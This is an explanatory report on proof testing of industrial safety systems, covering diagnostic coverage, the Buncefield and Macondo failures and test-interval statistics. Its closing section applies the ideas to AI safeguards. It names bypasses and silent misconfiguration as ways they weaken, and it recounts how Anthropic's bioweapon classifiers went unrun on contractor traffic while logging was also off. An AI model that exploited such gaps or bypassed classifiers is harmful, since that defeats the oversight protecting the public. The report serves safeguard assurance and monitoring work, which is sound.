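| Takes too long to close | 24% | 70% | 17% |
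| Minor leakage when closed | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Major leakage when closed | 8% | 0% | 0% |

The products add up to 65 per cent. Engineers score the test's reliability by answering ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the test has clear success criteria, whether it measures the actual movement of the valve stem and whether anyone analyses the results. The example scores 0.89, and multiplying this by 65 per cent gives a coverage of 58 per cent.

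The result is sensitive to individual judgements. The experts assumed that a partial stroke would reveal 70 per cent of valves that close too slowly, even though it measures only the first part of the movement. If it revealed none of them, coverage would fall to 43 per cent. The questions are also scored leniently. A "no" earns about half as much credit as a "yes", so a test with ten "no" answers would still have a reliability of about 0.5.

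The same method works for a full test, but with different revealabilities. If fully closing the valve reveals every failure in the example except leakage, the products add up to 80 per cent. More detailed versions divide the valve, actuator and solenoid valve into parts, such as springs and seals, and assess the failure modes of each part.

### How good the evidence is

Kriescher compares eight published estimates of coverage for the same basic test, in which technicians close a valve completely and time the closure without checking for leakage. The estimates range from 35 to 90 per cent. Part of the spread comes from different assumptions about what the valve has to do. Two sources assume it must seal tightly, which lowers their estimates because the test doesn't check for leakage. The estimates are also not all independent, since one is adapted from another.

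For Green and Bell's safeguard, with yearly tests and a ten-year overhaul, the PFDavg is 0.013 at 90 per cent coverage and 0.048 at 35 per cent. The choice between published coverage values therefore changes the calculated risk by a factor of 3.6, even though the equipment and schedule are the same.

Estimates for partial stroke tests also differ. The failure rates in HSE's example imply a coverage of 56 per cent, close to Rausand and Lundteigen's 58 per cent. The International Society of Automation group ranked 48 causes of valve failure and concluded that the simplest partial test, which records only whether the valve moved, cannot detect the four most common. These account for 62 per cent of failures, so coverage is at most 38 per cent. The most common cause is a fault in solenoids and other control components. In HSE's example, a solenoid failure is counted as one that the test reveals,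 but the group points out that such faults can leave the valve able to move but too slow or too weak for an emergency. According to Chemical Processing, measuring time, pressure and force during the test raises the coverage. The group's percentages are also expert judgements, because they come from a ranking based on its members' experience.

Manufacturers often state a coverage for their own equipment, but Lundteigen and Rausand advise operators to check it against the conditions of the actual test. For valves, according to Kriescher, the manufacturer's figure commonly applies to a test that includes a leakage check, while the operator's test has none. Gabriel and colleagues found in 2016 that few manufacturers supplied coverage figures for valves and other final elements.

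Field data would be better evidence, and Kriescher collected some from three sets of maintenance records covering 387 valves and about 54 million hours of operation. He counted failures to close and delayed closures as faults that a full stroke test reveals, and leaks as faults that it misses. This gave a coverage of 81 to 87 per cent. The calculation assumes that the test detects every failure to close, even when a valve stops just short of closed and its indicator shows it as closed. It also assumes that the records contain every leak, but Kriescher acknowledges that companies that don't test for leakage may not record it. Both problems make the estimated coverage too high.

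Coverage cannot be calculated from test records alone, because it is the number of faults found divided by the number present, and the records include only the faults found. Red teams have the same difficulty with bypasses that none of their members thought of. Kriescher's own model converts expert ratings such as "low" and "high" into numbers. Its results suggest that operators could double their usual test intervals, from six months to a year for partial tests and from one year to two for full ones. Such a model can make expert judgements more consistent, but it can't add failure modes that the experts left out.

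The missing information has to come from real demands or from a more thorough examination than the routine test. Green and Bell recommend testing a valve in its "as found" condition when technicians remove it for overhaul, before they clean or repair anything, and recording the result even if the valve will be scrapped. A valve that has passed every yearly test but fails this one probably has a residual fault. A plant with only a few valves and a ten-year overhaul will collect such results very slowly, so its coverage figure will rest largely on judgement for most of the equipment's life.

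## Carrying out a proof test so that the result can be trusted

The coverage figure in a PFD calculation applies to the test the engineer planned. Technicians may carry out a different test because the written procedure leaves something out, a step proves impossible on site, or somebody takes a shortcut. Green and Bell set out five stages for writing a test procedure and keeping it correct.

### From failure modes to a working procedure

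The first stage is to specify the test. *How to develop SIF proof tests*, a trade article from Control Global, explains that the procedure starts from the known dangerous failure modes of every component that has to work for the safeguard to act. For each failure mode, the engineer writes a step that would reveal it, or records that no step does. The procedure's coverage has to match the coverage in the PFD calculation. If the calculation counts slow closure as a fault that the test finds, the procedure needs a step that times the valve and a limit on the closing time.

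Green and Bell contrast a proof test with a functional test, which shows only that the safeguard responds when the dangerous condition is present. Suppose a sensor should trip at 10 bar but has drifted to 14. A technician who applies 20 bar and sees the valve close will report a pass. In a proof test, the technician raises the pressure slowly and records the point at which the sensor trips. The technician also measures the response time, tries each combination of redundant channels, and checks what happens when the signal or the power supply fails.

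In the second stage, a senior and competent person carries out the proposed procedure on the actual equipment, exactly as written. If a step doesn't work, for example because nobody can reach the sensor while the plant is running, the third stage is to correct the procedure and try it again. A correction that drops a step may lower the coverage, so the engineer needs to recheck the calculation.

The fourth stage is to check that the people involved are competent, preferably by formal assessment. The person who writes the test has to understand how the test method affects coverage. The technicians need a trade qualification, training in the site's hazards and an understanding of the safeguard's purpose. Whoever reviews the results needs skill in data analysis and enough authority to get changes made.

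The fifth stage is review, which continues for as long as the safeguard is in use. Green and Bell recommend regular audits to confirm that the procedure is still right, because equipment changes and technicians find better ways to test it. The test instruments also need checks. If a pressure calibrator turns out to be inaccurate, the operator has to recheck the equipment tested with it since it was last known to be accurate.

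### Recording what the technician found

A proof test record should include the result from before anyone adjusts, cleans or repairs the safeguard (the as-found result) and the result from after the technician has finished (the as-left result). Suppose the technician finds that a sensor trips at 14 bar instead of 10, resets it and tests it again. The as-found result is a failure and the as-left result is a pass. If the technician records only the pass, nobody will learn that the plant lacked proper protection for an unknown part of the past year.

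Repairing before testing has the same effect. A technician may grease a stiff valve or move it back and forth a few times before timing it, often intending to leave it in good order. The valve then closes on time and is recorded as a pass. A valve that sticks at the first command and moves at the second has failed its test, because in an emergency it must move at the first. If technicians routinely free valves before testing, the failure rate the operator estimates from the records will be too low.

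The as-left result matters because a test can disable the safeguard. To test without stopping production, technicians may close off the sensor from the process, disconnect wires or override the trip signal, and they have to undo every change afterwards. Green and Bell advise reviewers of a failed test to ask whether human intervention caused the failure, for example through a disconnected wire or an incorrect setting.

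The usual formula for PFDavg has no term for such mistakes. If a fraction p of tests leave the safeguard disabled until the next test, the mistakes add about p to PFDavg. Green and Bell's example safeguard has a PFDavg of 0.0070 with yearly tests. If one test in 100 leaves it disabled, PFDavg rises to 0.017 and the safeguard falls from SIL 2 to SIL 1. Monthly tests would reduce the contribution of ordinary hidden faults to 0.0006, but the total would still be just above the SIL 2 limit, because the 0.01 added by mistakes doesn't depend on the test interval.

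### Buncefield: a switch that its own test could disable

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was delivering petrol to Tank 912 at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. At 3.05 the next morning the tank's level gauge stuck. Because its reading stopped rising, its alarms did not sound. An independent high-level switch should then have sounded a final alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it did neither. By 5.37 petrol was spilling from vents in the tank roof, and soon after 6 o'clock the vapour exploded. More than 40 people were hurt, and the fire lasted five days. The COMAH Competent Authority, the joint regulator for major hazard sites in England and Wales, published the official account of the causes, *Buncefield*, in 2011.

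The switch had a weight hanging inside the tank. When the floating lid on top of the petrol rose far enough to lift the weight, a magnet rose with it and operated an electrical contact. A test lever allowed technicians to raise the magnet by hand. The lever had three positions:

| Lever position | Purpose | Effect on Tank 912 |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Test of the high-level alarm | Alarm sounds |
| Horizontal | Normal operation | Switch responds to the floating lid |
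| Down | Test when the same model is set up to detect a low level | Switch disabled |

The lower position had no use on Tank 912. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, and without it the lever could drop under its own weight. TAV Engineering, which designed and supplied the switch, had not made this clear to its customers. Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch in July 2004, left the padlock off, apparently because its staff thought it was only meant to prevent tampering. After the periodic tests, technicians left the lever either in the lower position or free to fall into it.

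Repeating the test would not have exposed the problem, because the alarm sounded when the technician raised the lever, whether the lever had started horizontal or down. The switch could therefore pass every test and be inoperative the whole time between tests. Recording the lever's as-found position would have revealed the problem, and an as-left check of the lever and padlock would have prevented it.

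A test on Tank 912 could leave the switch inoperative, with a PFD of 1, whereas the sawtooth curve assumes that each test leaves the safeguard working and returns its PFD to zero. Testing more often would only have given technicians more chances to leave the lever unsecured. After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal, so the switch no longer depends on anyone remembering to fit a padlock.

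The depot also kept tanks in use without a working switch for much longer than the hours or days that typical calculations allow for a repair. Staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 had failed, but they kept using the tank for about three months until Motherwell fitted the new one. Tank 911, which was busier, ran for at least nine months without a working switch. In Green and Bell's example, an average wait for repair of nine months with the plant running would add 0.0105 to the PFDavg of 0.0070.

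### Macondo: faults that the routine tests could not reach

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 people. The last physical barrier was the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the wellhead at the seabed. Its blind shear ram had blades and was meant to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. If the rig lost power, communications and hydraulic pressure, a "deadman" system was meant to close the ram automatically. Two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could each trigger it.

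Both pods had hidden faults, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014). In the blue pod, faulty wiring probably gave a false signal that the rig's power and communications had failed. The pod started monitoring for a loss of hydraulic pressure and drained its 27-volt battery before the day of the accident. The yellow pod's fault was in a solenoid valve that had to open before the ram could close at high pressure. The valve had two coils that should have pulled together, but someone had connected them so that their magnetic fields cancelled out.

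Investigators disagree about what happened next. BP's investigation, summarized by Bud's Offshore Energy (2010), concluded that the condition of the pods had very likely prevented the deadman system from working. The Chemical Safety Board, which had results from later tests, thinks the ram did move. One of the yellow pod's 9-volt batteries was probably flat, so only one coil received power and the valve opened despite the wiring. By then the drill pipe had buckled and lay off-centre. The ram punctured it without cutting it completely, and the well kept flowing. The board considers this the most likely sequence but doesn't rule out the alternatives.

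On either account, both pods had gone into service with serious faults. At the time, neither US regulations nor the industry's recommended practice required anyone to test the deadman system. A 2003 study for the offshore regulator had warned that the first sign of a fault in a deadman system would be its failure to work in an emergency.

The crew had to test the blind shear ram every week, but they could use the low-pressure system meant for routine closing. In an emergency, the deadman system used a high-pressure system, which included the miswired valve. Industry guidance called for weekly tests of all "operational components", which people generally took to mean the rams, so the low-pressure test satisfied the guidance.

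A test of the valve alone would also have found the fault. Both the manufacturer (Cameron) and the rig's owner (Transocean) had procedures for rebuilt valves that included energizing the two coils together. In that test, the miswired valve would have stayed closed. Transocean's emails suggest that someone rebuilt this valve on the rig, but neither the company nor the board could find a record of a test.

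For all these faults, the test was wrongly assumed to cover the function. The calculation includes every component on the emergency path, but the weekly test used a different path to the same ram.

After the accident, regulators required tests of the deadman system, but the Chemical Safety Board found that the recommended method does not reveal a single failed pod. The crew cuts off power and hydraulic pressure and watches whether the sequence runs, which it will if either pod works. Cameron's factory test avoids this problem by testing the two electronic modules in each pod separately. It also removes power and hydraulic pressure in both orders, and during this test the blue pod's wiring fault would have set off the sequence too early.

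Testing redundant channels only as a pair raises their PFDavg. With the failure rate from Green and Bell's example, two independent channels have a PFDavg of 0.000065 if technicians test each one every year. If the yearly test shows only that at least one channel works, a fault in one stays hidden until the other fails too. With an overhaul after ten years, PFDavg is then about 0.0008, roughly 13 times as high.

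Even a perfect test of the controls would have left out the cutting. Cutting pipe can damage the ram, so crews test it with no pipe in the way and rely on the manufacturer's figures for the rest. The assumption that the test resembles a real demand was therefore false as well. The ram could close across an empty bore, but its design did not allow for off-centre pipe. It also couldn't reliably cut the 6⅝-inch pipe that the rig had used for most of its drilling, although it had done so once, in June 2003. (The pipe in the ram on the day of the accident was a different size.)

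The examination of the recovered equipment shows how easily a test can change what it is supposed to measure. Investigators triggered the yellow pod's deadman sequence three times, and the ram closed each time, but late on the first. According to the board, both coils initially had power and held the valve shut until the weak battery ran down during the test, which released the valve. With the battery dead, the ram closed at once in the second and third tests. Anyone who saw only those two tests would have concluded that the pod was sound.

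### Signs that a test proves little

A reviewer can start by comparing where the test begins with where a real emergency would begin. The Chemical Safety Board reports that technicians at BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion occurred in 2005, tested a high-level alarm every six months by pushing its float up with a metal rod. The manufacturer's method was to raise the liquid level. The float had a defect that probably stopped it from rising with the liquid, but the test missed this because the rod lifted the float directly.

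Test conditions should also be compared with service conditions. When investigators first examined the Macondo batteries, they measured the yellow pod's 9-volt battery with no load, or with a load unlike the one it had to supply in service. A weak battery can recover some of its voltage when nothing draws current from it, so the fault appeared only when a later test applied a realistic load.

Records that contain only ticks can be a warning sign, because without measured values a reviewer cannot tell whether a valve is closing more slowly each year or a trip point is drifting. Green and Bell tell reviewers to look for these trends even when every test is a pass. If the form has only one space for the result, that space probably holds the as-left state. A reviewer should also ask how the technician knows that every isolation valve, wire and lever is back in its normal position, and whether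 anyone else checks.

A test procedure older than the equipment is also suspect. At Buncefield, the new switches installed in 2004 had a different test mechanism, but nobody carried out the formal change review, which should have covered whether the tests needed to change as well. According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, nobody at the site really understood how the new switch worked or what the missing padlock was for. Testers who can't explain what a part of a safeguard is for can't know whether they have left that part in the right state.

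Operators often know more than the test records show. IChemE also reports that maintenance tests at Buncefield found the high-level switch working while operating staff said it was not. The tank's gauge had stuck 14 times in roughly the three months before the accident. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, which cleared the symptom, and they often didn't log it. The operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck. One supervisor had asked for a second high-level switch because the gauges were so unreliable.

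An audit can confirm that a test programme exists without finding out whether it works. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the audits at Buncefield established that systems were in place but didn't check whether staff used them or whether they were effective. A reviewer would learn more from watching a technician carry out the test than from reading the paperwork. The reviewer should also ask operators what they would rely on in an emergency and check that it is on the test list. The control room screen at Buncefield had a red emergency stop button that was supposed to close all the tank valves. Nobody had ever connected it, several supervisors didn't know this, and the contractor had never tested it.

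## Choosing the test interval and revising it from results

Under IEC 61511, the frequency of proof tests "shall be determined through PFDavg or PFH calculation", as quoted in *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, a web page by the consultancy Risknowlogy. (PFH is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.) The operator takes the PFDavg that the safeguard has to achieve and calculates the longest test interval that achieves it.

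### The longest interval that meets the target

For a single device and a perfect test, PFDavg is λτ/2, so the longest permissible interval is:

τ = 2 × target PFDavg / λ

Suppose Green and Bell's safeguard, with a λ of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, must reduce the risk by a factor of 200. The target is then 0.005 and the longest interval is 6,250 hours, or eight and a half months. The operator would probably test every six months, because maintenance departments work in batches. *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Hauge and Lundteigen, 2008) gives typical intervals of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and sometimes 36, for the oil and gas industry.

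A test that misses some failures has to be run more often. If the target is 0.01, the test covers 90 per cent of failures and the overhaul comes after ten years, the faults the test misses contribute 0.0070. The faults it can find must then contribute less than 0.0030, which shortens the longest interval from 17 months to less than six. No interval meets a target of 0.005 with the same test and overhaul, so the operator needs a better test, an earlier overhaul or different equipment.

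Failures that disable two channels together have a similar effect. Two channels with the same λ and a target of 0.0005 could go 2.8 years between tests if they failed independently. If 10 per cent of failures disable both, the longest interval is about eight months.

### When the test takes the safeguard out of service

So far, shorter intervals have always been better. But technicians often have to disconnect a safeguard to test it, and if the plant keeps running, it has no protection in the meantime. If each test takes d hours, the safeguard is out of action for a further fraction d/τ of the time:

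unavailability = λτ/2 + d/τ

The first term grows with the interval and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative, λ/2 − d/τ², to zero gives the interval at which the total is lowest:

τ = √(2d/λ)

For Green and Bell's λ and an eight-hour test, this is about 3,160 hours, a little over four months.

| Test interval | Hidden faults (λτ/2) | Testing (d/τ) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.0006 | 0.0110 | 0.0115 |
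| 3 months | 0.0018 | 0.0037 | 0.0054 |
| 3,160 hours | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0051 |
| 6 months | 0.0035 | 0.0018 | 0.0053 |
| 1 year | 0.0070 | 0.0009 | 0.0079 |
| 2 years | 0.0140 | 0.0005 | 0.0145 |

Monthly tests find faults sooner than yearly ones, but they are worse overall because they disconnect the safeguard for 96 hours a year. Finding the exact optimal interval matters little, since testing every three months or every six gives a result within 7 per cent of the optimum.

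The lowest possible total, 0.0051, is just above the target of 0.005 from the earlier example. An operator who ignored the test time would choose a six-month interval and believe that the safeguard met its target, even though no schedule could meet it. Shortening the test would help more than rescheduling it. With a four-hour test, any interval between about six weeks and seven months would meet the target.

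In *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, an MIT nuclear engineering lecture, Golay (2005) derives the same formula with repairs included. In his example, a test takes 25 hours, one test in 100 leads to a 60-hour repair, and the equipment fails once in 10,000 hours on average. The best interval is 716 hours, or about a month. Golay assumes that the same share of tests leads to a repair whatever the interval. But if the repairs are for faults that developed since the last test, a longer interval means more repairs per test, and repair time no longer affects the best interval.

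Golay adds that, besides finding faults, tests exercise the equipment and keep the testers in practice. Tests can also do harm, and he considers human error typically the most important cause.

The operator can reduce the effect of d by arranging other protection during the test. If someone watching a separate gauge with a hand on a manual valve would prevent three-quarters of the accidents, eight hours of testing add as much risk as two unprotected hours. The best interval then falls to about 1,580 hours and the lowest total to 0.0025.

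If the plant is shut down for the test and the hazard is absent, the term d/τ disappears and PFDavg is again λτ/2. More frequent tests then always reduce PFDavg, if we ignore the wear and mistakes they cause, but lost production limits their frequency. According to Hauge and Lundteigen, operators usually fit such tests into planned shutdowns, which on the Norwegian continental shelf are at most 36 months apart. Where the shutdown schedule fixes τ, the designer has to find equipment with a low enough λ. With tests every three years and a PFDavg target of 0.01, λ can be at most 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, less than half the rate in Green and Bell's example.

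One could also choose the interval that minimizes the total cost of tests, failures and accidents. In *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data*, Vatn notes that this requires putting an explicit price on safety, which is controversial. He instead looks for the longest interval that keeps PFDavg within a target, and advises against starting a new installation with more than a year between tests.

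### Estimating λ from the plant's own failures

The first test interval is based on a failure rate from a database or a manufacturer. After some years, the operator can compare that rate with the plant's own test records. Green and Bell give the example of 750 identical devices in the same conditions over ten years, which is 7,500 device-years or 65.7 million hours. The devices failed 52 times, and 14 of those failures were dangerous. Dividing 14 by the total hours gives a dangerous failure rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

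To update λ, the operator counts the dangerous failures that a test or a real demand revealed and leaves out those that diagnostics detected, so the records need to show how each failure was found.

Even 14 failures leave some uncertainty about the true rate, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.3 to 3.3 × 10⁻⁷. Green and Bell use simple division when there are more than ten failures and recommend a method based on the chi-squared distribution when there are fewer. They also say that operators should generally change the failure rate in their calculations only if the observed rate is higher than the assumed one.

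Most plants have far fewer than 750 identical devices, so their own records contain too little data to replace the original estimate. A Bayesian update combines the two. The engineer expresses the original estimate as a probability distribution (the prior), then updates it with the test results. Engineers usually use a gamma distribution for failure rates because it makes the arithmetic easy. This prior is equivalent to having already seen a certain number of failures, called the shape, in a certain number of hours. For example, a prior with shape 2 and a mean of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour is equivalent to two failures in 1.25 million hours, or 143 years, of service.

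Suppose a plant has 20 valves with this prior and tests them yearly. In two years, or 350,400 valve-hours, technicians find three hidden failures. The engineer adds the real failures and hours to the imaginary ones:

updated λ = (2 + 3) / (1,250,000 + 350,400) = 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The failure rate has almost doubled. With yearly tests, each valve's PFDavg would be 0.0137. Six-monthly tests would reduce it to 0.0068, close to the 0.0070 the designer assumed, so the operator should halve the interval.

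The mean is only a best estimate. Vatn reads IEC 61508 as recommending a more cautious figure, with a 70 per cent chance of exceeding the true rate. He approximates it by taking the number of failures and adding 0.3 times the square root of that number. In the example, this gives a rate of 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ and, with six-monthly tests, a PFDavg of 0.0078, which is still within SIL 2.

### SINTEF's rules for changing an interval

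Operators also need to decide how much evidence justifies a change. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, has developed a set of rules for this. *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Håbrekke, Hauge and Lundteigen, 2023) updated SINTEF's 2008 and 2021 editions. Companies including Equinor, Aker BP and ConocoPhillips took part in the project behind the new edition, according to *New knowledge and specifications for a safe and more efficient process sector* (Ottermo, 2023). The rules below are from Hauge and Lundteigen's 2008 edition, so anyone applying them should check them against the latest one.

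The simplest method of revising the interval only doubles or halves it. Either change requires an observed failure rate far from the assumed one and enough data to make chance an unlikely explanation.

| Change | Observed failure rate | 90 per cent confidence interval | Force of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the interval | Less than half the assumed λ | Entirely below the assumed λ | The operator may consider it |
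| Halve the interval | More than twice the assumed λ | Entirely above the assumed λ | The operator must do it |

Hauge and Lundteigen apply this to 800 smoke detectors with an assumed λ of 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. At that rate, the plant would expect to find about 11 hidden failures in two years, but it found two. The observed rate is 0.14 × 10⁻⁶, with a confidence interval from 0.025 to 0.45 × 10⁻⁶, so the operator may consider doubling the test interval. The 20 valves with three failures meet the conditions for halving the test interval. Their observed rate is 8.6 × 10⁻⁶, more than five times the assumed rate, and even the lower end of the confidence interval, 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, is above the assumed rate.

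A second version allows smaller steps. Hauge, Lundteigen and Rausand (2009) point out in *Updating the failure rates and test intervals in the operational phase* that PFDavg depends on the failure rate and the test interval only through their product, so an operator can compensate for a change in one by changing the other. The engineer updates the failure rate λ by the Bayesian method, divides the assumed rate by the updated one and multiplies the result by the old interval. The engineer then rounds towards the old interval, to 1, 3, 6, 9, 12, 18, 24 or 36 months. The new interval can't be more than double or less than half the old one, and a full doubling or halving must also pass the confidence interval test.

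The worked example is a plant with 35 blowdown valves, which release gas from equipment in an emergency. The assumed λ is 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the valves are tested yearly, so the expected number of failures in three years is 2.7. Hauge and Lundteigen calculate the results for no failures and for one. The other rows use the same formula.

| Failures in three years | Updated λ (per million hours) | Calculated interval (months) | Interval under the rules (months) |
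|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 44 | 24 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 22 | 18 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 15 | 12 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 9 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 9 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 7 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6 |

Hauge and Lundteigen describe the rounding as conservative, which is true only when the interval gets longer. When it gets shorter, rounding towards the old interval leaves more risk. With six failures, the calculation gives 6.3 months and the rule gives nine. At nine months, PFDavg is 0.018, over 40 per cent above the 0.0127 that the designer assumed. If the designer's figure was close to the limit, the operator should round down.

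Vatn is stricter than Hauge and Lundteigen about lengthening the interval. He allows a single update to add no more than 50 per cent and no more than half a year, unless a thorough analysis supports a larger step. For the blowdown valves with no failures, he would allow 18 months where they allow 24.

*New method for updating failure rates and proof test intervals* (2020), a paper from SINTEF and NTNU, describes another way to judge an interval, which is to compare the PFDavg the plant has experienced with the PFDavg allotted to that group of equipment. This is useful when the original design was better than it needed to be, because the safeguard may still meet its target even if its failure rate is higher than assumed.

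None of these versions sets the interval from statistics alone. Hauge and Lundteigen also ask whether staff have recorded and classified every failure correctly, whether the test can reveal all the relevant faults, whether the manufacturer recommends more frequent tests, and whether several failures had the same cause. If sand has damaged three valves, or a technician has miscalibrated three sensors in the same way, the operator should remove the cause, because more frequent tests would only find the same faults sooner.

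Vatn lets the operator take credit for doing so. If a well-documented measure should eliminate a cause, each past failure from that cause counts as only 0.1 of a failure. Suppose two of the three failures among the 20 valves had such a cause. The count falls from 3 to 1.2 and the updated λ from 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, so yearly tests would keep PFDavg at 0.0088, within SIL 2. This is reasonable if the measure works, but Vatn acknowledges that the weights are based on judgement and not on empirical studies. An operator who wants to avoid extra tests also has a motive to be optimistic, so a reviewer should ask for evidence that the cause is gone.

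### Why a clean record justifies little

If the 20 valves had passed every test for two years, the updated λ would be 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, about a fifth below the original estimate. The calculated interval would be 15 months, which rounds down to 12 under the rules. The test interval would therefore stay at 12 months, whereas three failures halve it.

A clean record was likely anyway. At the assumed rate, 20 valves have an average of 0.56 failures in two years, and the probability of no failures is 57 per cent. Even if the true rate were twice as high, the probability of no failures would be 33 per cent. The probability of three or more failures at the assumed rate is only 2 per cent.

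After t valve-hours without a failure, the upper 90 per cent confidence limit for the failure rate λ is 2.3/t. For the 20 valves this is 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about four times the assumed rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. The 20 valves would need more than eight years in total without a failure to bring the limit down to the assumed rate, and a single valve would need 164 years. A single valve with a true failure rate ten times the assumed one would still have a one in four chance of passing every test for ten years.

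When a plant has seen no failures, Hauge and Lundteigen always combine its data with the original estimate. When it has seen one or more, they consider its data sufficient on their own if the number of failures multiplied by the total hours exceeds about 3 million. A plant with 500 smoke detectors accumulates more than 4 million hours in its first year, so one failure is enough. The 35 blowdown valves had one failure in 920,000 hours, which is well below the threshold.

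Their test for a group with no failures is also more lenient, leaving a 10 per cent chance that the true rate is above the limit, compared with 5 per cent for the two-sided interval they use for other groups. The blowdown valves with no failures qualify for a doubled test interval because their limit, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, is just below the assumed rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁶. At 5 per cent, the limit would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ and the interval could not be doubled.

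Vatn describes an even simpler scheme, which counts the failures in the latest round of tests. The operator halves the interval if the count is above 4nP + 1 and doubles it if the count is below nP − ½, where n is the number of devices and P is the target PFDavg. For 20 valves and a target of 0.007, the operator would halve the interval after two failures in one round but could never double it, because the lower limit is negative. The plant would need at least 72 valves for a round without failures to double the interval. Vatn prefers the Bayesian method, which makes better use of the data and also works for redundant channels.

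### Surveillance frequencies at nuclear plants

Operators of nuclear plants in the United States can also change how often they test their safety equipment, but they judge each change by its effect on the whole plant. The technical specifications in a plant's operating licence originally fixed the frequencies of these tests, called surveillances, so every change needed a licence amendment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now allows operators to move most of these frequencies into a programme they control, provided they follow a commission-approved method from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body.

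Under this method, engineers use the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how combinations of failures could damage the reactor core, to estimate how much risk a longer interval would add. A panel of plant staff reviews the estimate alongside the equipment's test history and the manufacturer's advice, and the plant monitors the equipment after the change. The plant can therefore test a pump much less often if it hardly affects the risk of core damage, while keeping the old schedule for an equally reliable pump with a more important function. A SIL target for a single safeguard reflects this difference in importance only if the original risk analysis accounted for it.

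### Wear and changes to the plant

All these methods assume that λ is constant, so they give a failure eight years ago the same weight as one last month when estimating next year's rate. But λ rises as valves wear. Suppose a plant tests 100 valves every year and finds 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 failures over eight years. The average is 0.015 failures per valve per year, which gives a PFDavg of 0.0075, within SIL 2. Over the last two years, however, the rate was 0.035, which gives a PFDavg of 0.0175, within SIL 1.

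Vatn recommends showing such trends on a simple graph, the Nelson–Aalen plot. After each round of tests, the engineer divides the number of failures by the number of valves and adds the result to the running total. A constant failure rate produces a roughly straight line. In the example, the line reaches only 0.03 after five years but 0.12 after eight, an upward bend that indicates a rising failure rate. Vatn counts every failure in full, even if the operator believes it has removed the cause, so the graph also shows whether the fix worked.

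The rules differ in how they treat old data. Hauge and Lundteigen count all data since observation began, except early failures from installation and commissioning and data from equipment that has since been replaced or redesigned. Vatn multiplies the old failures and hours by 0.9 at each update, which halves their weight after about seven updates. His method responds sooner to wear, but neither method would respond quickly enough if a whole group of valves reached the end of its life within a year or two.

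Shorter intervals compensate for wear only temporarily. Testing the 100 valves every six months would bring PFDavg back to 0.0088, but if the failure rate kept rising, the operator would soon have to halve the interval again. Replacing or overhauling the valves lowers the failure rate. *Optimization of maintenances following proof tests* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) combines the two approaches. In its model, the operator can carry out preventive maintenance after a proof test and then adjust the dates of later tests, as long as the safeguard still meets its SIL.

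A longer interval can itself change λ. Hauge and Lundteigen warn that material may build up in the seat of a valve that moves less often, and that a component may reach its wear-out period before the next test. Data from yearly tests can't show how the valve will behave when it is tested every two years. After lengthening an interval, the operator therefore needs to keep comparing the results with the original λ and be ready to return to the shorter interval. Hauge and Lundteigen suggest checking the number of failures every year and recalculating the failure rates every three years.

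Changes to the plant can immediately make its own past data irrelevant. A different fluid may corrode the valves faster, or a new make of valve may fail in ways that the old one didn't. Waiting for new failures would then mean running for years on an interval that nobody has justified.

Engineers can estimate the effect in advance with Vatn's procedure for new installations. They divide λ among the known causes of failure and multiply each part by a factor between 0.1, for a cause that no longer applies, and 5, for one that has become significantly worse. If corrosion accounts for half of a valve's failures and a new fluid makes it significantly worse, λ triples. To keep the same PFDavg, an operator who tests yearly would have to test every four months as soon as the new fluid enters the pipe.

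## Deciding which parts of the method apply to AI safeguards

Unlike a physical part that corrodes, a classifier on an AI model is the same program after a year in service, and it classifies a given piece of text much as it did on the first day. The formulas for test intervals start from a failure rate, λ, so anyone who wants to use them for an AI safeguard first has to identify a type of event that occurs at some rate.

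### Three ways an AI safeguard weakens

Somebody may misconfigure the safeguard or switch it off without noticing. Somebody may find a bypass even though the safeguard has not changed. The developer may also put a more capable model behind the same safeguard, so that each failure can cause more harm.

Of these, only a safeguard that is off without anyone noticing resembles a seized valve. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed such a case in August 2026, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons misuse in May 2025. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around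 133 million exchanges.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. Anthropic needs such settings because it lets some users work with models whose output the classifiers do not restrict. This one also turned off logging, so the records that could have revealed the fault were missing.

Anthropic later had a newer model search every message people sent in those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and red team exercises accounted for all but 62 of the rest. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, so there was probably no serious demand on the safeguard while it was off. Anthropic concluded that similar problems were more likely than it had thought.

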